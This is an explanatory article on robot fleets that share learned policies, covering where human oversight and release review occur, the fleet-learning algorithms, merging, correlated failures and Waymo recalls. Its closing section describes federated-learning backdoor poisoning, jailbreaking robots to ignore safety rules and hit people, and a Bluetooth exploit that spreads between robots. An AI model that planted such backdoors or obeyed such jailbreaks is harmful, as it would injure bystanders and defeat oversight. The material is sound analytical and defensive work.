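# Robots that learn from one another: oversight, shutdown and responsibility in networked fleets

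## What a learning robot fleet is, and where people can review it

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. For decades, engineers programmed that response in advance as a fixed list of positions for the robot's arm to pass through. Many newer robots instead run a policy, which is a learned program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. A company can copy one policy into many robots and keep training it on what any of them has experienced. A movement first made by a robot in one building can then be repeated by a robot in another building with a different owner. The answers to questions of safety, law and blame depend heavily on whether a person examined that movement before it spread, and on what exactly that person examined.

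### Policies, weights, fleets and updates

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on 96 robots that improved a shared policy from their own runs, gives the usual notation. At each moment the robot has an observation o, which combines camera images and joint readings, and an instruction g in ordinary language. The policy, πθ(A | o, g), assigns a probability to each possible short series of upcoming actions A, given o and g, so two runs at the same shelf can differ slightly.

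The θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They are stored in a file, and copying this file to a second robot of the same build gives that robot the skill without any practice. But an engineer who opens the file won't find an instruction for moving the arm past a shelf, and usually the only practical way to learn what new weights will do is to run them.

A fleet is a set of robots that connect to a common service and can receive the same software. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) distinguishes a fleet from a swarm, whose robots work together on one job in one place. Robots in a fleet run the same policy in separate places, such as different bins on an assembly line. The post also assumes that all the robots take the same kinds of sensor readings and can make the same kinds of movement, which in practice means they have the same or a very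 similar design.

An update is a new version of a policy, or of a single skill, that a company delivers to robots already in use. Machine-to-machine learning occurs when what one robot experienced or learned changes how another robot behaves, no matter how many people were involved in passing it on.

### The claim that one lesson reaches every robot

Public claims about such fleets often go further. Shimabukuro's *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (2026), written with an AI model's help, summarises a claim then circulating that a humanoid robot will learn a skill and pass it almost at once to thousands or even millions of others, "with no human oversight required". He traces the idea to the executives Brett Adcock of Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, and Elon Musk of Tesla, which is developing a humanoid named Optimus.

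Adcock's version dates from June 2025. That month he also faced questions at the Bloomberg Tech conference about his company's progress with the carmaker BMW, as Temkin (2025) reported in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*. In the interview that Shimabukuro quotes, Adcock said that the robots would improve every day in the market and "share that with the collective fleet". A child has to learn to walk, he said, but a robot fresh off the production line can use the network that the others already run. His claim is sound as a description of copying weights, but in the quoted passage he doesn't discuss who checks the network before other robots receive it. The word "instantly" appears in the headline that the website OfficeChai gave the interview, but not in the passage. The fleet he described also hardly existed yet. According to Adcock's own chart, which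 News.ru's *В американском стартапе роботов стало больше, чем сотрудников-людей* described, Figure had very few robots in early 2025, more than 100 by the end of that year and about 740 in the second quarter of 2026.

Musk's remarks are easier to check because the Dwarkesh Podcast published a transcript of his February 2026 interview. Dwarkesh Patel, one of the two interviewers, pointed out that Tesla's cars yield training data because millions of people drive them, but a company cannot put robots that do not work into service just to collect data. Musk agreed and proposed an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000 robots, perhaps 20,000 or 30,000, would practise different tasks in reality while millions of simulated ones practised in software. The physical robots would be used to correct errors in the simulation. He did not say there that a lesson would spread at once, or that nobody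 would check it. Earlier in the interview he did predict that companies made up purely of AI and robots will "vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop", but that was a forecast about businesses. Shimabukuro suspects that online summaries blended the two men's statements, and a remark like this one would have made that easy.

The speed in the claim is more realistic than it sounds, because updates can reach robots almost immediately, at least in a research system. *SOP* (2026), a paper from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes robots that fetch new weights from a central computer, typically within seconds to tens of seconds, and start using them between one run and the next. The learning itself took hours of robot work. Shimabukuro treats "instant" as rhetoric and puts the learning cycle at hours or days. It is harder to say whether people are no longer involved,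 because "no human oversight" can mean that any of several kinds of oversight is missing.

### Five points at which a person may be present

Training usually starts with actions for the robot to imitate, and people supply most of them. Understanding AI, a newsletter that surveyed this business in 2026, describes workers who steer robots directly, some through virtual-reality headsets, and others who do chores in gloves or exoskeletons that record their movements. One startup offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps. Figure also collects video of everyday chores. Alexander Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the company counts more than 86,000 active contributors a week.

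Once a policy works fairly well, the robots' own runs can do part of this job. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained a policy for 16 two-armed robots on a mixture of unaided runs and human interventions. In the 96-robot experiment, people gave the first demonstrations and corrections, and robots supplied the later actions to imitate. At this stage, "without human oversight" means that robots imitate movements no person made or corrected.

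Someone must also judge whether each run succeeded. In the 96-robot experiment, human operators did this and reset the scene for the next run. They gave each whole run a one-bit mark, y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives a rate of 30 frames a second, so a one-minute run has 1,800 frames but only one mark. Without people at this step, software would decide what counts as success. But keeping them is a weaker safeguard than "human-labelled" suggests, because they confirm only that the job got done and need not have followed the arm's path.

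The labels serve a training goal that someone chose. In the same paper, the goal is to find the weights θ that make success as frequent as possible. The score to maximise is J(θ) = E[y(τ)], where τ is one run and E is an average over runs. A near miss lowers this score only if the labellers count it as a failure. Developers can write more detailed goals, with mixed results. Understanding AI describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The researchers made no progress when they rewarded only the finished job. When they gave partial credit for steps along the way, the robot learned after 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. Adding 25 human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours and improved the robot's technique.

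A person sets the goal in each of these systems, even in a highly automated fleet. The realistic worry is that nobody has gone back to check what the goal leaves out, such as the distance between a robot's arm and a bystander.

A company can hold a release review, meaning the tests and human approval that an update must pass before robots receive it. The algorithm in *SOP* has no such step. The central computer adjusts the weights and streams them to all the robots for as long as training continues. This was research, and people could take control of a robot while it worked, so the omission is poor evidence of what companies do with customers' machines. There is little public information about what companies do. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that Figure's engineering team pushes updates over the air to the entire fleet. This suggests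 that somebody decides to send them, but the article does not describe what the team tests first. Shimabukuro asserts that responsible companies do not automate the decision to release an update, but cites no company's procedure. If an update were released without human oversight, nobody would have tested or approved the resulting behaviour as a whole, even if thousands of people had supplied demonstrations and labels earlier.

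Most people who hear "learning robot fleet" probably picture a robot working unsupervised, which is a different thing. When Figure streamed its robots sorting parcels in May 2026, some viewers suspected a hidden remote operator. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, insisted that the robots ran fully autonomously and without human supervision, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish who supplied the training data or approved the software.

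Other companies keep people on call. Robohub describes software that assigns remote workers to the robots that most need help, with ten or more robots per person. Those workers see the moments the software flags, and it may not flag a smooth, quick movement in the wrong place.

The five points vary independently. Figure says it relies on tens of thousands of people to supply actions and on no one to watch its robots sort parcels. AgiBot's research system is nearly the reverse, since a person may take over a robot mid-task but new weights go out without anyone's approval.

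### The shelf example

The accident described here, called the shelf example, is invented. Two warehouses belong to different companies and use the same model of robot to put boxes on shelves. Each shelf has a gap beside it that a worker in the next aisle can reach through. Robot A, at the first warehouse, normally swings its arm wide of the gap. One evening the policy produces a slightly different movement, which cuts across the gap and saves a second. Nobody is in the next aisle. An employee sees the box in place and marks the run as a success, and the run enters the shared training data.

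The training goal rewards finished placements and speed, but not keeping clear of places where a hand might be. Training therefore makes the shorter reach more likely, and an update that contains it goes out to the fleet. Robot B works at the second warehouse, where people restock from the next aisle all day. On its first shift with the new weights, its arm crosses the gap and breaks two of a worker's fingers, although no motor, sensor or brake has failed.

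| Party | Part in the accident | What it could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Built and sold both robots; runs the online service that delivers updates | Which robots received the new version, and when |
| Model supplier | Trains the policy; chose the training goal | The recording of Robot A's run, its label, and the results of any tests |
| Operator A | Uses Robot A, whose run supplied the new reach | That its own aisle was empty that evening |
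| Operator B | Uses Robot B; employs the injured worker | That its staff put their hands through the gap |
| Labeller, an employee of operator A | Marked the run as a success | That the box had reached the shelf |

The knowledge that would have prevented the injury was split between two parties. Operator B knew about the hands but had not been told that the robot's reach had changed. The model supplier had a recording of the new reach but knew nothing about operator B's aisle. No person had performed the movement, and nobody at the five parties had studied its path before Robot B repeated it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for this kind of harm, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

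In the example, we don't know whether the update went through a release review or whether anyone at operator B was assigned to watch the robot. Either fact could change who is to blame, and perhaps who has to pay.

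## How behaviour passes from one robot to others

In the shelf example, the model supplier receives a recording of Robot A's run from the first warehouse, trains the shared policy on it and sends new weights to Robot B. AgiBot's research fleets learn in much the same way. Robots can also send their own weights to a server that merges them, pass on a skill written as a program, or share what they have learned directly with one another. The route matters for oversight because it determines what a reviewer could look at, which may be a video, a readable program or only a file of numbers.

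### Pooled experience

Robots that pool their experience send recordings of their runs to a central computer, which trains one policy on all the recordings. *Learning from Fleet Experience* calls its version Collective Experience Learning. The aim is to let a fleet keep improving without needing more and more people to demonstrate or correct movements.

People still do that work at the start. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on human demonstrations. Operators then watched robots attempt the task and took over when something was going wrong, and the policy learned from the operators' movements. Average success was 36.3% after the demonstrations and 81.0% after the corrections. The robots started to learn from their own runs only after both stages.

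From this point on, a robot attempts the task alone. After an operator marks the run, the recording goes to the cloud. Successful runs enter a shared store of movements for the policy to imitate, where new runs replace the oldest. The policy is never trained to imitate failed runs, but the software uses them to pick out the successful movements on which the policy most needs training.

The system takes up to three seconds from near the end of the failed run, leaving out the last third of a second in case the operator noticed the failure late. It turns each frame into a list of numbers combining camera image features with the robot's joint positions. Then it searches every stored successful run for the stretch that most resembles these three seconds, frame by frame and in the same order. It trains more on the ten closest stretches, with an extra second on either side of each. So when one robot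 fails to insert a charging plug, the system trains more on moments when other robots saw a similar scene, held their arms in a similar position and got the plug in.

Training works with short series of actions, each H = 30 frames or about a second long. Every series i in the store has a priority w_i. After the nth search, the software recalculates it:

w_i(n) = ρ · w_i(n − 1) + Σ |A_i ∩ R| / H

The sum runs over the retrieved stretches R, and |A_i ∩ R| is the number of frames that series i shares with a stretch. In words, the old priority shrinks by a factor ρ, which is 0.88, and the series then gains the fraction of its frames that the search retrieved. The chance that training picks series i is its share of all the priorities:

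P(i) = w_i / Σ w_j

A new series starts with a priority of 0.5. If the next search retrieves all of it, its priority becomes 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. A series that the search does not retrieve falls to 0.44, so training picks the retrieved one more than three times as often. Both priorities then shrink at the same rate, so the advantage fades only as later failures raise the priorities of other series and new recordings arrive with a priority of 0.5.

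A system like this would give Robot A's shorter reach an extra way to spread. If a third robot dropped a box at a similar shelf, the search could use the last three seconds before the drop to retrieve Robot A's successful run. That would add more training on the shorter reach, even if reach had nothing to do with why the box fell. The search compares only images and joint positions, so it can't take account of the hands that come through the gap in another building, which appear in neither.

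The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a small enough training step of this kind raises the expected success rate J, and raises it more than imitating successful runs at random would. The proof treats a task as a chain of independent stages. If stage k fails with probability φ_k, the whole task succeeds with probability

J = (1 − φ_1)(1 − φ_2) …

and practising a successful movement from stage k improves J in proportion to J · φ_k². Take a task with two stages, which fail 10% and 40% of the time. Practice on the less reliable stage is then worth 16 times as much, so it makes sense to favour it. The proof assumes that the search really does give at least as much weight to the stages that fail more often, and that the successful runs come from the current policy and not from an older version.

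### What the 96-robot experiment found

The researchers tested the final policies on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% in 120 trials per task, which is too few to show much about rare accidents. Only the task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box used all 96 robots, and the other four tasks used 16 or 32. The success rate for phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Six people who steered the robots remotely had a 75% success rate on the same task, with individual rates from 25% to 95%.

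Smaller fleets did much worse at phone packing, and some ended up below where they had started:

| Robots supplying experience | Success after training (79.2% before) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment can't show whether the number of robots or the amount of data made the difference. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not have collected enough varied successes to cover the situations in which the policy failed.

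For oversight, the results with four and eight robots are more informative than the headline figure. In those experiments the policy imitated only movements from attempts that a person had marked as successful, and its performance still got worse. The resulting policy therefore needs testing even when people have labelled the data.

Faster updates didn't reliably help either. With 16 robots, the success rate at phone packing was 75.0% when a new version took over every 100 training steps, 86.7% at every 500 and 80.0% at every 1,500. Very frequent updates may leave too little time to gather experience with each version. This evidence comes from only one task, but it suggests that a company may have performance reasons, as well as safety reasons, not to share every lesson immediately.

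The policy in this system runs on cloud servers, and the robots don't receive its weights. Each robot sends its camera images and joint positions and gets back a short series of actions, tagged with the version of the policy that produced them. An owner who compared the software on a robot before and after an update might find no difference, because the new weights are on the servers. Training took seven to eight hours per policy. If training used all 10,000 planned steps, a new version took over roughly every 20 to 25 minutes.

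During the 96-robot run, the fleet completed about 24 runs a minute outside the lunch break, and operators had to judge each one while also watching for safety problems. The training procedure has no step at which a person approves a new version before it starts to control robots.

Operators can judge more than whether the robot finished the job, though. In the final trials, the researchers counted stool assembly as a failure if the robot poked the table, and flower arranging as a failure if it moved the vase by more than two centimetres. A similar rule in the shelf example could fail any run in which the arm entered the gap, but someone would first have to know that the gap mattered.

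### Learning from corrections and rewards

In Collective Experience Learning, people stop supplying movements once the fleet starts to learn from itself, but they continue to do so in *SOP*, the earlier AgiBot system that streams new weights to its robots. Ten robots shared one policy for restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. An operator took over when a robot was about to fail, and the central computer trained the policy on these corrections, along with the robots' own runs and older demonstrations. The paper names Fleet-DAgger, a method for dividing a few human supervisors among many robots, as its closest predecessor.

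For each task, the computer has to decide how much of its training should use recent recordings and how much should use the old demonstrations. It compares the policy's average recent error on the two kinds of data, ℓ_new and ℓ_old:

share of new data = exp(α · ℓ_new) / [exp(α · ℓ_new) + exp(ℓ_old)]

The constant α is greater than 1, which favours new data, and the system keeps the share of new data between 20% and 80%. When robots run into something unfamiliar, the error on new recordings rises and training shifts towards those recordings. This helps the fleet adapt within hours, but it also means that the latest recordings, which people have had the least time to examine, can make up most of the training for a task.

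Companies would want this anyway because it improves robots quickly. With the best method the researchers tried, success rates after three hours were 94%, 96% and 98% on the three groups of tasks. In a separate test on groceries, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success and four needed 72. For a weaker starting policy, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of fleet learning raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. A company that holds back shared experience until someone has reviewed it loses some of this speed.

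*Learning while Deploying* builds on the same infrastructure but learns from rewards. A run earns 1 if it ends in success and 0 if it doesn't. A separate network, called the critic, uses these rewards to estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking a series of actions a in a situation s. Since the reward comes only at the end of a run that may last several minutes, the critic has to work backwards. It learns to match this target:

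Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ^H · V(s′)

Here r is any reward earned during the series, s′ is the situation the series leads to, and V(s′) is a somewhat optimistic estimate of that situation's value, based on actions the system has already recorded. If a robot often succeeds after gripping a teapot firmly, the actions that lead to a firm grip gain value too. The critic also learns from failed runs which situations tend to end badly.

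Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. The target is

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π_β is a fixed copy of the policy that learned from human demonstrations, and λ sets how strongly value counts. Because π_β multiplies the whole expression, movements that the original policy would almost never make should remain rare. This is some protection against bizarre behaviour. Robot A's shorter reach is only slightly different from its usual one, however, and would fall well within the limit.

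The factor γ also favours speed, even when the reward seems to cover only success. It is 0.9999 for each time step, and there are 30 steps in a second, so a success that comes one second sooner is worth about 0.3% more. In the experiment, the average time for the long tasks fell by almost 24 seconds compared with the policy trained on demonstrations. The paper attributes this to fewer hesitations and retries, which is plausible and mostly welcome. But in the shelf example, a shortcut across the gap could gain an advantage even if nobody had written "save time" into the training goal.

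The paper reports an average score of 95% for 16 robots on eight tasks, compared with 76% for the policy trained only on demonstrations. The average combines two measures, so it isn't the share of runs in which the robot finished the job. For four grocery tasks, the score is the share of successful runs. For four longer tasks, such as making tea or packing shoes, trained evaluators scored each step. A robot got full marks for a clean success, half marks for a small imperfection or a single retry, and nothing after several failed attempts. The average on the longer tasks was 91%.

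People were heavily involved in the training. The system began with about 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours of what the paper calls play data, in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. Operators could also take over during the fleet's four hours of online training. Play data could teach a fleet about hazards that its robots have not yet encountered. For example, an operator at the second warehouse could have steered an arm across the gap and recorded the result as a failure. The existing method doesn't use play data for safety, and the paper lists as a limitation that the method does not "explicitly model execution safety".

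The system sent the robots new weights every 50 training steps. Over eight hours with 16 robots, half of the deliveries arrived within 38 seconds and 99% within 55 seconds. A robot's finished run typically became available for training after 41 seconds. One robot's movement could therefore start to influence the others within minutes, although a single run out of the 1,604 collected that day would usually have a very small effect.

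The three systems differ in where they keep people and in what reaches a robot:

| | *SOP* | *Learning while Deploying* | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fleet | 10 robots | 16 robots | 96 robots |
| Policy | One for three groups of tasks | One for eight tasks | A separate one for each task |
| Human movements during fleet learning | Corrections | Corrections | None |
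| What a robot receives | New weights | New weights | Actions from the cloud |
| Length of fleet learning | 3 hours | 4 hours | 7 to 8 hours |

### Merged weights

All three systems collect video, and a warehouse may not want footage of its staff and stock to leave the building. Its robots can instead train on site and send only their weights to a server. The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, which Google researchers devised for training on people's phones. For two robots, the formula is

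θ_new = (n_A / n) · θ_A + (n_B / n) · θ_B

where n_A and n_B are the amounts of data each robot trained on and n is the total. Suppose Robot A trained on 300 runs and Robot B on 100, and a particular weight is 0.2 in A's network and 0.6 in B's. The merged weight is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The server does the same for every other weight, of which there are more than two billion in a policy like the one in *Learning while Deploying*. Both robots then receive the merged network and continue from there.

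Plain averaging can fail badly because two networks may do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. For example, two robots might each train a tiny network to keep an arm centred between the left and right edges of a shelf. In Robot A's network, neuron 1 measures the distance to the left edge, L, and neuron 2 measures the distance to the right edge, R. The output, which sets how far the arm moves, is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, or L − R. In Robot B's network, neuron 1 measures R, neuron 2 measures L, and the output is neuron 2 minus neuron 1. This is also L − R, so the two robots behave identically.

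Averaging the two networks produces neurons that each measure half of L plus half of R. Neuron 1's output weight is +1 in one network and −1 in the other, so it averages to zero, and the same is true of neuron 2. The merged output is therefore always zero, and the arm never corrects its position, even though both original policies worked.

The server can fix this by matching up the neurons before averaging. If it swaps Robot B's two neurons, the networks become identical and the average works. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) does this for recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. Its method, FLEET-MERGE, uses "soft" permutations, which don't have to pair each neuron with exactly one other. It can merge more than two networks and can do so repeatedly during training. The paper reports that FLEET-MERGE outperformed the baselines by over 50%, and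 introduces a set of simulated tool-use tasks for testing such methods. It also helps to start all the robots from the same weights and merge frequently, because the neurons then diverge less.

Lining up two robots' neurons before merging their policies doesn't resolve differences in what the robots have learned to do. If one has learned to pass a post on the left and the other on the right, no ordering of their neurons guarantees that the merged policy will choose a side.

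Merging also changes what people can review. Someone at each site can still mark runs as successes or failures, and someone still chooses the training goal. In the shelf example, the model supplier had a video it could have watched. With merging, it receives no recording, only a large set of numbers in which Robot A's shorter reach can't be seen. A release review would therefore have to rely almost entirely on running the merged policy. Good results from each robot's own version wouldn't be enough, because they don't carry over to the merged policy, which no robot has used.

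### Skills written as programs

A reviewer can see much more when robots share a skill as a program. A program for the shelf task might have the robot find the shelf, move its gripper to a point in front of it, place the box and withdraw. The receiving robot already has a function for each step, so the program only has to call them in the right order with the right values.

RoboEarth, a European research project of the early 2010s, kept an online database from which robots could download maps, models of objects and "action recipes", which described a task step by step. Each recipe also listed the parts and abilities a robot needed to carry it out, and software could compare this list with a description of the robot.

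This route makes changes easier to review before release. If someone changes the program so that the gripper passes closer to the shelf, a line or number will differ, and a reviewer can compare the two versions in minutes. A program can also contain an explicit limit, such as a minimum distance from the gap. An online store for robot skills would be a good place for such checks, because every skill would pass through it before reaching a customer.

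A robot's program may not specify how the robot moves. A command such as "Place the box" could call a learned policy whose weights determine the path of the arm, so an update to the policy could change the movement without changing the program. Even without a learned policy, separate planning software often chooses the path between two points. A reviewer who approves the program's text has approved the order of the steps, but still needs to know which version of each function will carry them out.

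Readable code is also useful only if someone reads it. Language models can write programs for robots, and a company could send those programs to its fleet automatically. The robots could then make a movement that no person had performed, using code that no person had written or read. Investigators could at least read the code later.

### Direct exchange between robots

RoboEarth's robots shared knowledge through a central database. In embodied evolution, robots pass what they have learned directly to one another. Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack tested this around 2000 with eight small robots that had to find a light. Each robot ran its own very simple neural network and broadcast some of its weights to robots nearby. Robots that reached the light more often broadcast more often, and those doing badly were more likely to accept the weights they received. Useful weights spread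 through the group without a central computer to collect results or decide which robot was best.

A person could still set the goal, which was built into the rule for broadcasting. Nobody had to label runs, because the robots measured their own success. There was also no single new version for anyone to approve, because each robot could end up with its own mixture of weights from its own trials and from several other robots.

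A company that updates its warehouse robots through a central server can review each release in one place and refuse to send it. If the robots exchanged updates directly, each would need its own test for what to accept. For example, it could refuse any weights that lack the manufacturer's digital signature. But requiring the manufacturer to sign every change restores a central approval step and removes much of the benefit of direct exchange.

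AgiBot's three published systems don't work this way, because their robots depend on central computers for new weights or for their actions. Figure's robots don't appear to work this way either, as its engineering team pushes updates to the whole fleet. The two robots in the shelf example also belong to different companies and stand in different buildings, so they could exchange weights only over a network that somebody had set up and agreed to. Whoever did that would be a sensible person to ask about review.

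### Robots with different bodies

Robot A and Robot B are the same model, which makes sharing much easier, but what one robot learns may not suit another of the same model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives an example from the stage when operators were still correcting the robots. When all the corrections came from a single robot, the resulting policy was tested on two robots kept aside for that purpose, and it succeeded in 1 of 120 trials at charging a phone and 2 of 120 at assembling a stool. Before those corrections, the policy had succeeded 19 times at charging the phone and 76 times at assembling the stool.

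The researchers suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Robots of the same model can also differ slightly in their hardware and calibration. With corrections from eight robots, success rose to 59% for the phone and 80% for the stool. These results cast doubt on the claim that a lesson learned by one robot immediately benefits all the others, even when their designs are identical, at least for precise work. Training may need data from many robots to produce a skill that doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one machine.

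Sharing a policy is more basically difficult when robots differ in design. The policy in that experiment produces 16 numbers for each time step, seven for the joints of each arm and one for each gripper. A robot whose arms have six joints cannot use the seventh number, and if a joint is in a different place, the same command produces a different movement. The policy also needs images from three cameras with particular views. The paper leaves fleets of mixed designs to future work.

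To pass a skill between robots with different bodies, developers need to describe it in terms that apply to both. They could record where the gripper should be and which way it should point, and leave each robot's software to calculate the joint angles. That software needs the length of each part of the arm, the range of each joint and the positions the arm can't reach. It also has to detect when the robot can't do the task at all, because a path that is easy for a long arm may force a shorter one to stretch to its limit or stop halfway.

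Two robots can move their grippers along the same path without being equally safe. It takes six numbers to fix the position and direction of a gripper, so an arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while holding its gripper still, as a person can with a hand flat on a table. In the shelf example, a second model of robot might copy Robot A's usual wide movement perfectly at the gripper and still put its elbow through the gap. A company that shares skills between models would have to check the path of the whole arm for each model.

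## How one fault becomes a fault of the whole fleet

Robots that run the same policy have the same faults. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several machines fail for the same reason, so that having more of them gives no protection. In the shelf example, every robot that received the update could make the shorter reach, and the injury at the second warehouse revealed a defect in all of them.

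### The same average, but much larger losses

Suppose any newly trained policy has a 1% chance of containing a hidden defect, and a fleet has 1,000 robots. If each robot had its own independently trained policy, an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 would be faulty. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically falls from its average, would be √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Almost every such fleet would have between 1 and 20 faulty robots.

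If all 1,000 robots instead share one policy, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of faulty robots is still 10, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

Many real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes, for instance if each warehouse had its own variant of a common policy. For N robots that each have a chance p of being faulty, the standard deviation is

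√(N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · r])

where r is the correlation between any two robots' faults. It is 0 for independent policies and 1 for a single shared one. With r at only 0.1, the standard deviation is already about 32, ten times the figure for independent policies. Separate variants may therefore protect a fleet less than their number suggests.

This would matter a great deal to an insurer. If each faulty robot led to €20,000 in claims, the expected cost would be €200,000 for either fleet. If the robots ran independent policies, a reserve of €400,000 would cover the claims more than 99% of the time. If they shared a policy, the insurer would usually pay nothing, but once in a hundred cases it would owe €20 million. Insuring more robots that run the same policy would only increase that amount. The insurer would do better to cover fleets whose policies have little in common, or to cap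 what it pays for any one release.

A shared policy makes inspection easier for a regulator in one way. If the regulator picked 50 robots from the independent fleet, it would have only about a 40% chance of including a faulty one. With a shared policy, one robot is enough in principle, as long as the test brings out the defect, so it makes sense to test that robot in more situations instead of testing more robots. However, past accidents are a poorer guide, because the regulator should expect a long run of faultless releases before a bad one. Each release is also a new risk. If a company releases 12 versions a year, each with a separate 1% chance of a defect, there is about an 11% chance that at least one is defective.

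The comparison assumes a 1% chance of a defect for both fleets, but a company with a single policy can spend its whole testing budget on it. If the extra testing cut that chance to 0.1%, the average number of faulty robots would fall to one, although in the worst case all 1,000 would still be faulty.

A robot can also have the defect without hurting anyone. If only 50 of the 1,000 faulty robots worked at shelves where people reach through the gap, the other 950 would injure nobody. After the first injury, people near the other 49 could be protected, but only if someone recognised the cause and acted quickly.

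### Near misses that count as successes

A defect can enter the shared policy through an accurate label, as Robot A's shorter reach did. Marking every run that injures someone as a failure is not enough to prevent this. For illustration, suppose the usual wide reach drops one box in 50, so it succeeds 98% of the time. The shorter reach drops only one in 100, but at a busy shelf it also hits a hand once in every 500 runs. If a broken finger and a dropped box each count as one failure, the shorter reach has a success rate of 100% − 1% − 0.2% = 98.8%, and a policy trained to succeed as often as possible would learn it.

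The company could make an injury count as much as 100 dropped boxes, which would reverse the preference. But the penalty has no effect until an injury appears in the data. If an injury happens once in 500 runs, there is an 82% chance that 100 runs at busy shelves would include none. To teach the policy before anyone gets hurt, people would have to mark near misses as failures too.

### When an improvement breaks something else

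Developers can also introduce a fault while trying to improve the policy. The clearest public example is from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. American carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described how its cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

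Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this before the prediction method changed.

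Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September, and the first incident that Waymo later traced to it occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after they noticed such incidents becoming more frequent. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first incident. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect.

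The new software could easily have passed a test that checked only whether it predicted other drivers better, because the fault lay in how its predictions affected another part of the system. This kind of fault could be harder to find in a learned robot policy, because the policy may have no separate prediction feature whose effects engineers can follow.

The correction may not have fully worked either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus violations it was reviewing happened after the company reported the repair complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one where a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had made significant improvements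 and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026.

### When the same behaviour becomes dangerous elsewhere

Robot A's reach became dangerous only at the second warehouse, where people worked in the next aisle. Waymo had a comparable problem with water. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is a sensible response to a shallow puddle, but this flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter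 flooded roads* (2026). WPXI also mentions that a car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April, an incident that does not appear in Waymo's chronology.

On the day the car was swept away, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its whole fleet could drive, though it didn't yet have software that solved the problem. Similarly, a robot company could switch off a new skill at sites with a particular feature, such as shelves that people can reach through. It would first need a reliable record of which sites have that feature.

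### Poisoned data and infected robots

The faults described so far began with people who meant no harm, but a fleet that learns from its members can also learn from an attacker who controls one of them. Researchers call it poisoning when someone supplies training data or weights intended to make the resulting policy misbehave.

Poisoning is harder to notice when robots send weights instead of video. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a single participant in federated averaging could plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model, which still performed well at its main task. A release review that tried only ordinary tasks could miss it. Their experiments used image recognition and text prediction, so they don't show how well the attack would work against a fleet of robot arms.

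Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, discuss a different attack called jailbreaking, in which someone gets a robot controlled by a language model to ignore its safety rules. They warn that an attacker could use this to make a robot deliberately collide with people. Jailbreaking one robot doesn't change the shared weights, so the other robots don't inherit the bad behaviour. But they share the weakness, so wording that works on one will probably work on the rest.

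An attack can spread between robots even if they don't learn from one another. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). An attacker within range could take complete control of a robot, which could find others nearby and take them over without further human help.

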